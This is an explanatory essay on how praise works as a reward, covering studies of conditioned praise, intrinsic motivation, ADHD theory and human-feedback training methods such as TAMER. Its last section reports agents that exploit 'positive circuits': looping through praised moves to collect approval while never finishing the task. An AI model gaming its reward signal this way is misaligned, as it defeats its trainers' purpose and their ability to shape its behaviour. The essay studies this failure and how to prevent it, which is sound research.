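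In *A comparison of two pairing procedures to establish praise as a reinforcer*, Dozier, Iwata and colleagues (2012) tested two ways to make praise motivating. The twelve participants were aged 17 to 56 and had intellectual disabilities, and none had responded to praise in a five-minute test. For each participant, the researchers chose ten phrases the person was unlikely to have heard as praise, such as "keep on rockin' in the free world", and said them enthusiastically.

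In the first study, four people heard a phrase every 15 seconds and immediately got a favourite snack, whatever they were doing. After every 200 pairings, the researchers spent ten minutes praising a simple action, such as touching a knee, without giving food. Three of the people, Jill, Lily and Bill, hardly ever performed the action, even after 1,600 to 2,400 pairings. The fourth, Ben, responded to praise only at first, and the researchers called his result inconclusive.

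The simple learning rule for expectations predicts that this method will work. Food always followed the praise and never came without it. Each of the ten phrases was paired with food about 20 times (200 pairings in all), which should have raised its value from 0 to 0.88 even at a slow learning rate of 0.1.

In the second study, eight other people got praise and a snack together, but only when they performed an action such as raising an arm. When the snacks stopped, four of them kept performing the action for praise alone and did little when they got no praise. Praise also increased other actions that had never earned these four a snack. The other four nearly stopped performing the action once the snacks ended.

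Dozier and colleagues suspect that praise gained value in the second study because people had to earn it together with the food. They add that they did not design the studies to be compared directly, and the procedures differed in other ways. Before each session of the second study, the researchers prompted the person to perform the action and experience that session's consequence. In the first study, they prompted the action but withheld the consequence. Jill, Lily and Bill then rarely performed it, so they had few chances to discover that it earned praise. Their test was also harder because praise had to start a new behaviour, not just maintain an established one.

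Language skills may also have played a part. All four people for whom earned pairing worked could follow instructions of three to five steps, but only one of the four for whom it failed could. With only eight people, this difference may be due to chance.

Later work supports pairing praise with rewards that have to be earned. In *The Effects of Contingent Pairing on Establishing Praise as a Reinforcer*, children with autism received praise together with a reward that already motivated them, but only when they pressed a button. Afterwards, they pressed more for praise alone than when pressing earned them nothing, and six pairing sessions in a row had a stronger effect than three.

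Another remedy is to find out what kind of attention a person already likes. Newman, Roscoe and Schaefer (2026), in *Generality of a Paired-Stimulus Preference Assessment*, had two people with autism choose between pictures of different social interactions, then used the interactions as rewards for increasingly complex tasks. Each person's preferred interactions worked better. Few researchers do this. According to *On the Identification and Use of Social versus Nonsocial Reinforcers*, a review of recent behaviour-analytic articles, those that tailored rewards to the individual used leisure items 64% of the time, food 39% and social rewards only 6%.

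### Praise that only sometimes leads to anything

Where the second study by Dozier and colleagues succeeded, praise kept working after the snacks ended, even though a conditioned reinforcer should lose its value when nothing follows it. The researchers note that the phrases were new but resembled things people had said to the participants all their lives, and came with a familiar tone of voice, eye contact and facial expressions. The snacks may have strengthened an old association instead of creating a new one.

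In other studies, praise lost its value. Dozier and colleagues describe a 1966 experiment in which Lovaas and colleagues taught participants that approaching the experimenter on hearing "good" would earn them food. The participants could then press a lever that produced only the word "good". They kept pressing for many sessions as long as the word still signalled food at other times. When it no longer did, they eventually stopped, even though food still arrived occasionally. A more recent study, which Behaviorist Book Club summarises, used similar training to make a praise phrase rewarding for four children with autism. The training worked at once for all four, but the effect did not last.

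Praise therefore needs some backing from other rewards, such as food. Occasional food can make behaviour more persistent, but it may also make the learner feel worse. Vetmeduni Vienna's *Clicker training for dogs* (2020) reports that in the university's experiment comparing training methods, clicks that were only sometimes followed by food had a negative effect on the dogs' welfare.

People also keep track of how reliably others approve of them. In a 2011 study by Jones and colleagues, adults in a brain scanner received positive social feedback from three peers, each at a different rate. Participants gradually came to respond faster to the faces of the peers who approved more often, and they rated those peers as more likeable. Activity in the ventral striatum, a part of the brain's reward system, rose and fell with the approval they had learned to expect. But the peers who approved more often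 also gave more approval in total, so the liking may reflect the amount of approval as much as its reliability.

### A theory about anticipation in ADHD

Even reliable praise would only weakly motivate a learner who has trouble anticipating rewards. The psychologist Gail Tripp and the neuroscientist Jeff Wickens think that this happens in attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Their paper *Reinforcement, Dopamine and Rodent Models in Drug Development for ADHD* proposes that the dopamine response usually shifts from a reward to its cue, but that this shift is partial or missing in children with ADHD. They call this a *dopamine transfer deficit*. *Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD* emphasises that this theory concerns the timing of the dopamine response, whereas other theories attribute ADHD to reduced dopamine activity.

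Suppose a teacher says "well done" on Monday for work that will earn extra playtime on Friday. In most children, the words come to trigger a dopamine response, which strengthens the behaviour at once. If a child's dopamine response still occurs only at the playtime, it comes four days later, too late to strengthen what the child did on Monday. Occasional rewards cause a similar problem, because a child who does not respond to the praise gets no dopamine signal when no reward follows.

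The theory predicts that praise will be weak to the extent that it only signals another reward. If a child also finds approval pleasant in itself, immediate praise should still work, because the child doesn't have to anticipate a later reward. *How to Improve Behavioral Parent and Teacher Training for Children with ADHD* lists a stronger preference for immediate over delayed rewards among the theory's predictions.

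Brain scans give this theory some support. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* reviews several studies in which people with ADHD had weaker activity than usual in the ventral striatum while they waited for a reward. In one study, a region behind the forehead was more active than usual when the reward arrived. The review concludes that people with ADHD have normal sensitivity to reward but trouble anticipating it. However, these scans measure changes in blood flow, not dopamine, and weak anticipation would also fit other theories of ADHD.

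*Conditional Learning Deficits in Children with ADHD can be Reduced* reports an experiment suggesting that if children with ADHD have trouble anticipating rewards, the trouble is only partial. Children with and without ADHD did tasks with longer and longer delays until their performance fell off. The researchers then offered them up to €10 for correct answers, and in later tasks gave each correct response its own distinctive reward. Both changes helped the children with ADHD. A bigger reward would help under almost any theory of weak motivation. The benefit of distinctive rewards is better evidence that the children could anticipate rewards, because the usual explanation is that a learner comes to expect a particular reward and uses that expectation to choose. Children who could not anticipate rewards at all should gain nothing from it. But the result does not refute the dopamine theory,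 which allows for a weakened response as well as an absent one.

A sharper test of the dopamine transfer theory is what happens when rewards stop. According to *Working memory and inhibitory control deficits in children with ADHD*, the theory predicts that unrewarded behaviour will fade faster than usual in children with ADHD, and that occasional reward will do less to make it last, whereas the rival dynamic developmental theory predicts slower fading. The same paper notes that the transfer theory makes no specific predictions about working memory or the ability to hold back a response, so it is at best a partial account of the disorder. It was still being presented as a hypothesis in 2024. Even if the theory is wrong, parents risk little by praising a child immediately and giving promised rewards promptly and consistently.

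### How people interpret praise

A dog can learn what usually follows a word of praise, but a person may also wonder why someone said it, and the answer can change its effect. Psychologists have studied this mostly through *intrinsic motivation*, the wish to do something for its own sake. In a typical experiment, people work on an interesting puzzle, some with a reward and some without. The researcher later leaves them alone with the puzzle, without a reward, and records how long they choose to continue.

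Since 1971, Edward Deci and others have found that people who lose a reward for an activity can end up less interested in it than people who never had one, which psychologists call the *undermining effect*. If rewards only built up an expectation, people who lost them should return to their original level of interest. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) combined 128 studies in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* to see when the undermining effect occurs. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

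| Reward | Effect on free choice | Effect on reported interest |
|---|---|---|
| For taking part in the task | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| For completing the task | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| For performing well | −0.28 | Not significant |
| Positive feedback | +0.33 | +0.31 |

Tangible rewards, such as money and prizes, reduced motivation on both measures, while praise and other positive feedback increased it. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of +0.33 means that the average person who got positive feedback continued for longer than about 63% of those who got none. An effect of −0.40 means that the average person rewarded for taking part continued for less time than about 66% of those who were not.

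Tangible rewards tended to do more harm to children than to college students, and praise tended to help children less. This matters because children are the people adults most often try to motivate with stickers and praise.

Deci and colleagues attribute the pattern to how people interpret rewards. A reward weakens people's sense of acting by choice when they experience it as an attempt to control them, while feedback that they are competent strengthens their interest. Praise can have either effect. "You found a clever way to do that" gives information about the work, but "Good, you did exactly as I told you" draws attention to who is in charge.

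The finding about tangible rewards set off a long dispute. Judy Cameron and David Pierce had analysed the same literature in 1994 and concluded that rewards did only limited harm, which teachers could easily prevent. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, called that analysis seriously flawed and its conclusions incorrect. Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) responded with a new analysis in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*. They found that rewards increased motivation for dull tasks but reduced it for interesting ones when the rewards were tangible, expected and only loosely tied to performance.

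Some of the disagreement over whether rewards undermine interest is about which tasks to count, because an average over interesting and dull tasks can hide two opposite effects. A sticker can't undermine a child's interest in reading if the child hates reading to begin with. The two sides disagree much less about praise, because both found that it increases motivation for interesting tasks.

These experiments used a different standard from Dozier and colleagues, who counted praise as effective if people did more while receiving it. Praise could meet that standard and still leave a person less interested once it ended. Conversely, a single honest compliment might not make someone do more today but might persuade them to return to the activity next week.

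An average effect of +0.33 also leaves room for praise that does nothing or does harm. In a 2002 review of praise and children's intrinsic motivation, Henderlong and Lepper argued that much depends on whether the child takes it as sincere. If so, they concluded, praise helps most when it:

- credits causes that the child can control, such as effort;
- supports the child's sense of acting freely;
- conveys competence without relying too heavily on comparisons with others;
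- sets standards that the child can reach.

Inflated praise can discourage children with low self-esteem, who are also more likely to receive it. Brummelman and colleagues reported in 2014 that adults give these children more inflated praise, such as "incredibly beautiful" instead of "beautiful". The adults probably meant to be kind. In one of the experiments, children copied a painting, received inflated praise, ordinary praise or none, and then chose what to copy next. After inflated praise, children with low self-esteem were more likely to avoid difficult pictures, while children with high self-esteem were more likely to choose them. A child who doubts her ability may take "incredible" as the standard for her next drawing and pick something safe.

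### Six ways for praise to fail

Praising more often or more warmly fixes none of the failures below and makes several of them worse. When praise does not work, it is more useful to look at when the learner responds and when it does not.

| Failure | What the trainer is likely to see | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Never paired | Praise does no better than silence, even when it comes at once | Let the learner earn praise and an effective reward together, or use a kind of attention it already likes |
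| Not contingent | The learner enjoys the praise, but its behaviour does not change | Praise only when the behaviour occurs |
| Too late | The learner repeats whatever it did just before the praise | Mark the right moment with a short word or click |
| Already expected | The learner responds to the sight of the treat and ignores the word | Say the word before the treat comes into view |
| Disbelieved | The person shrugs the praise off or asks what the speaker wants | Praise less, and name something specific and true |
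| Felt as control | The person works while someone is watching and loses interest afterwards | Describe what went well and leave the next choice to the person |

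## What happens when approval arrives late, early or only on request?

A click helps a dog trainer mark the right moment, but no signal from a person is instant, because the person has to see the behaviour, judge it and move a thumb. The delay matters little while a dog is holding a sit, but much more for the frog in the maze, where a press meant for one step can easily arrive during the next.

TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement") deals with this lag through a credit assigner, which divides each approval signal among the agent's recent steps. *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013) describes this as one of the method's three modules. The second, a regression model, learns from those shares to estimate how much reward the trainer would give for each action in each state. The third, an action selector, takes the action with the highest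 estimate.

The action selector in *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) is myopic, with the discount factor γ set to 0. Knox and Stone justify this by assuming that the trainer has already thought ahead. Someone who approves of a turn towards the water does so because the turn leads there, so the agent doesn't need to add up later rewards. Knox and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that the trainer has to micromanage the agent. Agents that do add up future approval can get stuck in positive circuits, which are loops of praised moves that never finish the task.

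Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, found that an agent explored enough in their tasks even though it always chose the move with the highest estimated approval. Such an agent could keep repeating the first move that earned praise, but a trainer who keeps punishing a bad move eventually pushes its estimate below that of another move, which the agent then tries. This only works if the trainer can recognise a bad move and knows that a better one exists.

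### Dividing a key press among recent steps

Knox and Stone treat each press as a reaction to a single recent step, without knowing which one. They assume a probability distribution f for the trainer's delay and give each step the probability that it was the target:

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

Here step i began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it. For the step still in progress, $t_{i-1}$ is 0.

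Suppose the trainer's delay is equally likely to be anything between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, and approval comes 0.4 seconds after the frog began a new step. If the delay was between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds, which is one third of the range, the trainer was reacting to the new step. If it was longer, the trainer was reacting to the previous step. The new step therefore gets one third of the credit and the previous step gets two thirds. A naive agent would give the new step all the credit, because it credits whatever it is doing when the reward arrives.

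Discounting would be the wrong remedy for this kind of delay. Food is worth less to an animal that has to wait five seconds for it, but a person who presses a key half a second late is giving the same judgment as one who presses it instantly, and only the step it refers to is uncertain.

Knox and Stone's 2008 paper suggested a simpler method for fast tasks, in which older actions get exponentially less credit. But this gives the most credit to the newest action, which the trainer has had the least time to see. The 2009 rule gives no credit to actions in the last 0.2 seconds, because reaction-time studies suggest that people cannot respond faster than that.

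The 2021 survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* describes two ways to train the regression model on these shares. The first treats each press as one example and compares it with the credit-weighted average of the model's predictions. In the frog's case, a press of +1 when all predictions are 0 gives an error of 1. With a learning rate of 0.3, the estimate for the previous step rises by 0.2 and the estimate for the new step by 0.1. The second treats each step as one example, with the total credit that step receives as the target. One press then gives the previous step a target of 0.67, and three presses at almost the same moment give it a target of 2.

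Mistimed approval gives some credit to a step the trainer did not mean to reward. This does little harm if the neighbouring steps vary, because the intended step gets a share of the credit every time while the rest is spread over many different steps. But if the same step always follows the intended one, it keeps getting credit meant for the intended step.

TAMER doesn't update its model when the trainer gives no feedback, because the trainer may have looked away or may have left satisfied. It also assumes that approval depends only on the action, not on how well the agent has been doing lately. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) rejects that assumption.

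### From Tetris to bowling

The early experiments differed greatly in how fast the agent acted, and so in how much they depended on dividing credit.

| Task | Trainers | Time per action | Assumed delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 9 | More than 1 second | None |
| Mountain Car | 19 | About 0.15 seconds | 0.2 to 0.6 seconds |
| Atari Bowling | 9 | About 0.05 seconds | 0.2 to 4 seconds |

TAMER learned Tetris quickly, but the game did not test its credit rule. The agent chose only where each piece would land, so trainers had time to react to one choice before the next. At worst, the agent repeated a bad placement once before the punishment took effect. Four of the nine trainers had no background in computer science. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further. Knox and Stone suspected that TAMER's simple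 model and the way it updated, rather than the trainers, kept it below the best self-taught programs.

Mountain Car tested TAMER on fast actions. A simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to climb out. Under TAMER's credit rule, if a trainer's press arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. Over twenty attempts, the TAMER agents took less total time than two versions of a standard reinforcement learning program, although the version tuned for all twenty attempts caught up after the first five. The agents of the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than that version. Knox and Stone did not run TAMER without its credit rule, so the experiment does not show how much the rule contributed.

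*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the simple model with a deep neural network that could learn from the images on the screen. It paired each press with every recent frame of the game and weighted each pair by the probability that the press was about that frame. At 20 frames per second, a window from 0.2 to 4 seconds before each press covers about 76 frames. Trainers gave feedback about once every 25 frames, so a typical frame fell within the windows of three presses.

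Despite this blur, the agents outscored the trainers' average after seven minutes of training and an expert player after fifteen. Six of the nine trainers produced an agent that played better than they did. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same images. A wide window probably does little harm in bowling, because for each ball the player decides only where to stand, when to release it and whether to make it spin. In a game where good and bad moves alternate within a second, the same window would mix them together.

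### When the assumed delay is wrong

Nobody knows a trainer's true delay in advance. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) used simulated trainers to test what happens when a learner's assumption about the delay is wrong. An agent had to get through a small maze, and a program signalled approval of each move that brought it closer to the goal and disapproval of the others. In the delayed condition, 30% of the signals came at once, 60% came one step late and 10% came two steps late. The learners that allowed for delay incorrectly assumed that all three delays were equally likely.

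When approval arrived without delay, an agent that added it to the maze's own reward learned better than one that ignored it. With delay, this advantage disappeared. DQN-TAMER learns separate estimates for approval and for the maze's reward, then combines them when it chooses an action. It did best even when its assumption about the delay was wrong.

A calculation shows why a wrong assumption can be better than none. The table gives the average share of credit each step receives when the delays follow this experiment's true pattern.

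| What the learner assumes | Intended step | Step after | Step before | Two steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 30% | 60% | 0% | 10% |
| Three delays equally likely | 33% | 23% | 30% | 13% |
| The true probabilities | 46% | 24% | 24% | 6% |

The naive learner gives the intended step almost as much credit as the learner with the wrong assumption does, but it gives twice as much to the step after, so it learns most about the wrong move. With three equally likely delays, the intended step gets the most credit, but only by a narrow margin.

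Arakawa and colleagues tested a mild mistake, because the assumed range included every true delay. A range that missed the true delay altogether would be much worse. If a trainer takes 1.5 seconds to react and the assumed window ends at 0.8 seconds, all the credit goes to behaviour at least 0.7 seconds after the intended moment, and more presses reinforce the error. DQN-TAMER could also learn from the maze's own reward, which an agent trained by approval alone does not have.

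A fixed distribution also can't account for any change in a trainer's delay during training. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) study a related form of feedback, in which a supervisor watches a robot and takes the controls when it goes wrong. People supervising a simulated car sometimes failed to react in time, and sometimes saw a small mistake but waited to see whether the car would recover. A supervisor who takes over just before the car hits a tree shows it how to avoid the tree, but not how to avoid drifting off the road.

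Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of delay using a simulated humanoid robot and an expert program that intervened after small, medium or large errors had built up. Each data set was the same size. The robot's average reward was 4,165 with the earliest interventions, 3,714 with the intermediate ones and 3,343 with the latest. Its runs ended in failure about three times as often with the latest interventions as with the earliest.

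The car learned poorly when the researchers labelled all 30 steps before each intervention as bad, presumably because many of those steps were fine. In their own method, supervisors instead rate how late each intervention was, using four levels that range from a minor slip to a crash that had already happened or could no longer be prevented. Supervisors can give these ratings after all the driving is over.

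The ratings allow fair comparisons between stretches of driving. If a tolerant supervisor steps in, the driving must have been worse than anything an equally tolerant or stricter supervisor let pass. The method turns these comparisons into a penalty for each action using the Bradley-Terry rule, which is also used to train the reward models of chatbots. On a simulated highway, 34% of runs with this method ended in a crash or off the road, compared with 85% for a car that only imitated the interventions. With less accurate ratings, the method's share rose to 58%. The benefit was much smaller at a simulated intersection, where the share was 40% instead of 45%.

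Trainers who give approval late may therefore be able to help by saying roughly how late they were. This is extra work for them, but it replaces a guess based on the average person's delay with information about the particular case.

### Approval for what comes next

The methods so far all assign a signal to past behavior. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, found that people also reward a robot for what it is about to do. They asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a video-game kitchen, to bake a cake. Trainers dragged the mouse up to send a positive message or down to send a negative one, and could click on an object first to make the message about that object. The instructions described these messages as feedback and said that trainers could not tell Sophie what to do.

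Many people still tried to guide the robot's next action. Feedback about an object should concern the last object the robot used, but for eight people, fewer than half of their object messages did. The clearest evidence came when the robot faced a shelf holding an empty bowl or baking tray. The robot had not yet achieved anything with either, so praise for one could only mean "use this next". Fifteen of the 18 people gave such praise. Many said in interviews that they had used object messages to point out what the robot should or should not use next.

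The robot's learning algorithm treated every message as a reward for the current situation and the action that had led to it, so praise for the bowl might strengthen a turn towards the shelf or whatever else the robot had just done. TAMER would also misassign the credit, since its delay distribution gives none to actions that come after the press. Extending the distribution to cover later actions would not solve the problem. If the robot ignored the bowl and picked up the eggs, picking up the eggs would get the credit, even though the person was encouraging a different action.

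All but one of the trainers still taught the robot to bake the cake. Many also used object messages less over time, after noticing that these had no special effect. People can evidently adapt to a learner that misinterprets their feedback, at least when they closely watch what it does next.

Thomaz and colleagues gave guidance its own channel in the next version of the game. The left mouse button sent feedback, and the right button directed the robot's attention to an object. If guidance came before the robot acted, the robot tried to choose an action that involved the object. After negative feedback, the robot undid its last action where possible, so that the trainer could see an immediate response.

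Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in another paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, tested a robot with guidance in a second user study and reported significant improvements on several measures. Some of the gain probably came from the extra information. The robot had between two and seven actions to choose from at any time, and pointing to an object can rule out most of them, while a reward only grades the action it has already taken. We therefore can't tell from the improvement how much damage the misread praise had done. But a second button is easy to add, and it removes the need to guess whether a message is about the past or the future.

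### Approval on request

A system could avoid much of this guesswork by choosing when to ask for approval. Each answer would then relate to a known behaviour, and answers would arrive more steadily. The amount of unprompted feedback is hard to plan for. Most of the Tetris trainers stopped giving it after five games, while the kitchen trainers gave more and more rewards per action as they saw that their feedback was helping.

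Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared prompted with volunteered approval. Participants in virtual-reality headsets sorted crates by colour in a simulated workshop. One robot carried crates to and from them, and two others moved about in the background. On a feedback screen, participants could answer the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. One group could open the screen whenever they liked, while the other saw it each time the robot had taken three crates to the conveyor belt. Afterwards, all participants filled in a questionnaire about how safe they had felt.

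| | Prompted | Volunteered |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 23 |
| Average number of responses | 9.22 | 5.24 |
| Average share that were positive | 0.93 | 0.78 |

The extra answers seemed to add little burden, as the researchers found no credible difference between the groups in mental workload or time spent on each answer. But volunteered approval tracked people's sense of safety better. People who had felt unsafe were more likely to have given low ratings if they had chosen when to rate.

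The averages suggest why, since they imply roughly 0.6 negative answers per person in the prompted group and 1.2 in the volunteered group. Prompting produced more answers but fewer negative ones, and a person who gives a thumbs up almost every time provides little information about when the robot came too close. A reward model trained on such answers would have very few examples of what to avoid.

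The result is only suggestive. The estimated difference in how well approval tracked perceived safety was 1.0 on the statistical model's scale, with a 95% credible interval from 0.13 to 1.9, so the true effect could be large or close to zero. The researchers also calculated how close the robot came to hitting the person in the five seconds before each response. Volunteered approval may have been more sensitive to these near misses, but the interval for that difference included zero.

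Coroiu and colleagues point out two flaws in the prompted condition. The prompt appeared just as the robot finished a delivery, when people may have been pleased that the job was done. The robots also stopped automatically when they came within a metre of anyone, so the distance was always literally "sufficient", even if it felt too small. The wording was the same for both groups, so it cannot easily explain the difference between them, but the timing can. A prompt straight after a robot had passed close by might have drawn more complaints.

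All the participants worked at the research institute that ran the study, and the researchers excluded four others who had given no feedback. They measured perceived safety only once, at the end, so they could compare it between people but not over time. The robots did not learn from the answers, so the study does not establish which kind of approval would train a better robot.

A sensible design would probably use both requested and volunteered feedback. Occasional prompts would show whether a silent person is content or has stopped paying attention, and an always-available button would let people object when something goes wrong. Some consequences appear only after both opportunities have passed, which is the reason for collecting hindsight feedback.

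### The moment of a correction as evidence

TAMER treats the delay between an action and a person's response as a nuisance to correct for. But when someone steps in can also be a clue to what they want. If a person grabs a robot arm as soon as it turns towards a red hole, red was probably the wrong colour. If they wait until the arm is almost there, the colour may be right and the aim slightly off.

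Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tested this idea on 3,585 corrections by 120 people. Each person supervised a real robot arm that tried to put blocks through holes of the matching shape and colour. Participants could grab and move the arm at any time. They believed the robot was learning from them, but it was following planned paths, some of which led slightly off target or to the wrong colour.

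The researchers first trained a model to predict when a person would intervene, given the arm's path and the goal. They then used Bayes' rule to reason backwards from the moment of the correction to the goal:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{time}, \text{path}) \propto P(\text{time} \mid \text{goal}, \text{path})$$

This version of the rule assumes that all goals are equally likely beforehand. Suppose there are two possible holes and, under the model, the chance of a correction at this moment is 30% if the person wants the left one and 5% if they want the right one. A correction now raises the probability that they want the left hole to 30/35, or about 86%, before they have moved the arm.

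Wang and colleagues combined this estimate with where the person grasped the arm and which way they first pushed it. For corrections made in the first 90% of the path, the combination identified the goal more accurately than either timing or position alone. When they included corrections from the last 10%, adding timing made the estimate worse than using position alone. By then people usually grasped the arm close to the goal, so position already provided most of the information about it. Timing also added nothing once a person had finished the correction, because people usually let go very near the right hole.

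The method is therefore most useful for an early guess, which could let a robot start helping before the person has finished pushing. Wang and colleagues tested it only on recorded data, and just 6.5% of the data came from corrections in the first 70% of the path.

The prediction model suggests that people intervene based more on whether the arm is moving as they expect than on how far it still has to go. The model did better with several features of the motion than with the usual single measure of how efficient the path was. Efficiency still mattered for later corrections, as did whether the arm was heading straight for the goal. Leaving out the distance to the goal improved most predictions.

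What people expect may also depend on how capable the robot seems, but the evidence is mixed. Zhu and colleagues assumed that supervisors become more tolerant as a robot improves, and asked theirs to behave that way. But in an earlier analysis of the same block-placing experiment, Wang and colleagues found that people tended to step in sooner when the robot appeared more competent, and sometimes when it needed no correction. The tasks were different, and a supervisor may trust a car to recover from a small drift but have little patience with a skilled arm that hesitates. A robot that interprets the timing of corrections would have to learn whether its supervisor becomes more or less tolerant as it improves.

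## What goes wrong when an agent adds up praise as if it were reward?

Approval can arrive on time, be credited to the right action, and still lead an agent away from its goal. People who train agents give more praise than punishment, so an agent that adds up future praise may be able to collect more by never finishing the task.

Nearly all trainers give more praise than punishment. In Thomaz and Breazeal's simulated kitchen, 69.8% of the messages were positive. Sixteen of the 18 trainers sent more praise than punishment even in the first quarter of the session, when the robot was usually at its worst. Knox and Stone added up the feedback of 46 people who had taught TAMER agents to play Tetris or drive the car in Mountain Car. Forty-five gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. The 45 included eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear even ten lines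 a game.

### A loop worth more than the goal

Suppose the frog in the maze stands one cell from the water. The trainer gives +1 when the frog enters the water, which ends the episode. If the frog steps away, the trainer gives −0.5, and if it then steps back, +1. Every good move earns more than every bad one, so a myopic frog, with the discount factor γ at 0, goes straight into the water.

A frog that looks further ahead can also step away and back forever. Seen from the cell next to the water, that is worth

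$$-0.5 + \gamma - 0.5\gamma^2 + \gamma^3 - \dots = \frac{\gamma - 0.5}{1 - \gamma^2}$$

| Discount factor γ | Value of entering the water | Value of looping forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.11 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 |
| 1 | 1 | Unlimited |

Looping earns more than reaching the goal once γ passes about 0.82. Knox and Stone call such a loop a *positive circuit*, a repeatable series of moves whose total reward is positive. Programmers had already seen the same problem with hand-written bonus rewards, but Knox and Stone were apparently the first to connect it with human trainers.

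At γ = 0.99, the trainer could stop the agent from repeating this loop by pressing the praise button 25 times for entering the water. Punishing the step away with −1 would be easier and would give the loop a slightly negative value. But a maze of 30 cells contains many loops, and the trainer would have to make sure that none of them has a positive value. Knox and Stone expected people to find that very unnatural.

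### How far ahead the frog should look

Knox and Stone first tested the idea on old data, using the reward models of 19 people who had taught TAMER agents Mountain Car. They had a new agent maximise each model's predicted reward at 15 discount factors (γ). At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, in which the car failed to leave the valley within 400 steps. At γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. The cars that failed collected more predicted approval than the cars that succeeded. However, all 19 people had trained a myopic agent, and they might have given different feedback to a far-sighted one.

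The frog experiment removed this doubt because each trainer taught an agent that used the discount factor being tested. Seven to ten people trained the frog at each of five values of γ (0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1). Training ended when the frog had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. Success fell steadily as γ rose. Frogs at γ = 0 reached the water all five times significantly more often than frogs at 0.9 or 1, but the difference between 0 and 0.7 could have been due to chance.

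At every discount factor γ, the frogs that never reached the water had been trained with higher ratios of praise to punishment than all the frogs that did. The highest ratio among the successful frogs fell as γ rose. Some trainers seem to have noticed and become harsher. At γ = 0, every trainer gave more praise than punishment, but at 0.99 and 1 most gave more punishment. One trainer at γ = 0.9 remarked that the frog hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked.

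Afterwards, Knox and Stone searched the reward model from each session for loops with a positive total reward. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 models, or 83% (a preview earlier in their article gives 86.6%). Half of the trainers who punished more than they praised had still created such a loop.

Most earlier researchers had kept γ low for human reward without explaining why. Programmers who write their own reward formulas rarely set γ below 0.9, but Cobot used 0.7, Thomaz and Breazeal's robot used 0.75, and TAMER used 0. Positive circuits are a good reason to keep γ low when the reward comes from people.

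### Removing the end of the task

A far-sighted frog avoids the water because reaching it ends the episode and therefore the praise, so Knox and Stone tried a version in which the frog experiences reaching the water as a move back to the start of the maze, where it can receive more praise. They call this a *continuing* task, as opposed to an *episodic* one.

In the example above, suppose the trainer gives +1 for every step along the right route. A frog that repeats the route forever then earns 1 per step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99. The loop beside the water is still worth only 24.6.

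The repair also makes a trainer's general level of generosity harmless. If a trainer adds the same amount c to every reward in a continuing task, the value of every policy rises by c/(1 − γ), so the best policy stays the best. In an episodic task like the frog's, a positive c favours policies that take longer to finish.

Knox and Stone repeated the frog experiment in this form with 107 trainers. Success no longer depended on γ for values below 1, and the rate of full success was highest at 0.99. They say nobody had successfully trained such a far-sighted agent before with live human reward over time steps of this length.

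Looking ahead also had benefits. Knox and Stone tested the frogs that had learned the route by starting them in ten cells off that route. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 frogs found the water from all ten. When the researchers blocked the usual route near the end, 9 of those 19 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. Some of the far-sighted frogs had evidently learned where the water was, whereas a myopic frog has learned which move people praise in each cell. The frogs may also have explored different cells during training, which could explain part of the difference between discount factors in the first test.

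### When the agent cannot plan everything

Between moves, the far-sighted frog recalculated the value of all 30 cells about 40 times. Few real systems have this advantage, because an agent can't recalculate every value in a large task. Most algorithms therefore concentrate on situations close to the current one. Knox and Stone built a frog that works this way by simulating 40-step paths from its current cell.

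This frog did much worse, even in the continuing maze. The median trainer needed 250 steps to get it to the water for the first time, compared with 70 for the frog that planned over the whole maze. Knox and Stone suspect that praise was again the cause. All values start at zero, so after some praise the cells near the frog look better than cells it has never considered. The frog stays where it is, so the trainer has no chance to reward it for going anywhere else, and it can't learn the value of the water until it gets there.

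Starting with higher expectations of unknown cells would make the frog explore more. But if it wandered through the whole maze while its trainer pressed the punishment key, it would seem unable to learn and would wear the trainer out.

With this weaker planner, the continuing version of the maze was no longer clearly better than the episodic one. In Mountain Car, a similar limited planner did better in the continuing version at every γ from 0.3 up, but its performance still declined above 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9.

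The last experiment added a black pit, closer to the start than the water, that sent the frog back to the beginning. Punishing everything can work when the water is the only exit, but here it teaches the frog to jump into the pit. The frog with full planning in the continuing version again did best. When the learning objective is wrong, a more capable agent can do worse at the task. In the episodic version, the weaker planner reached the water ten times more often than the stronger one, probably because it was worse at finding positive circuits.

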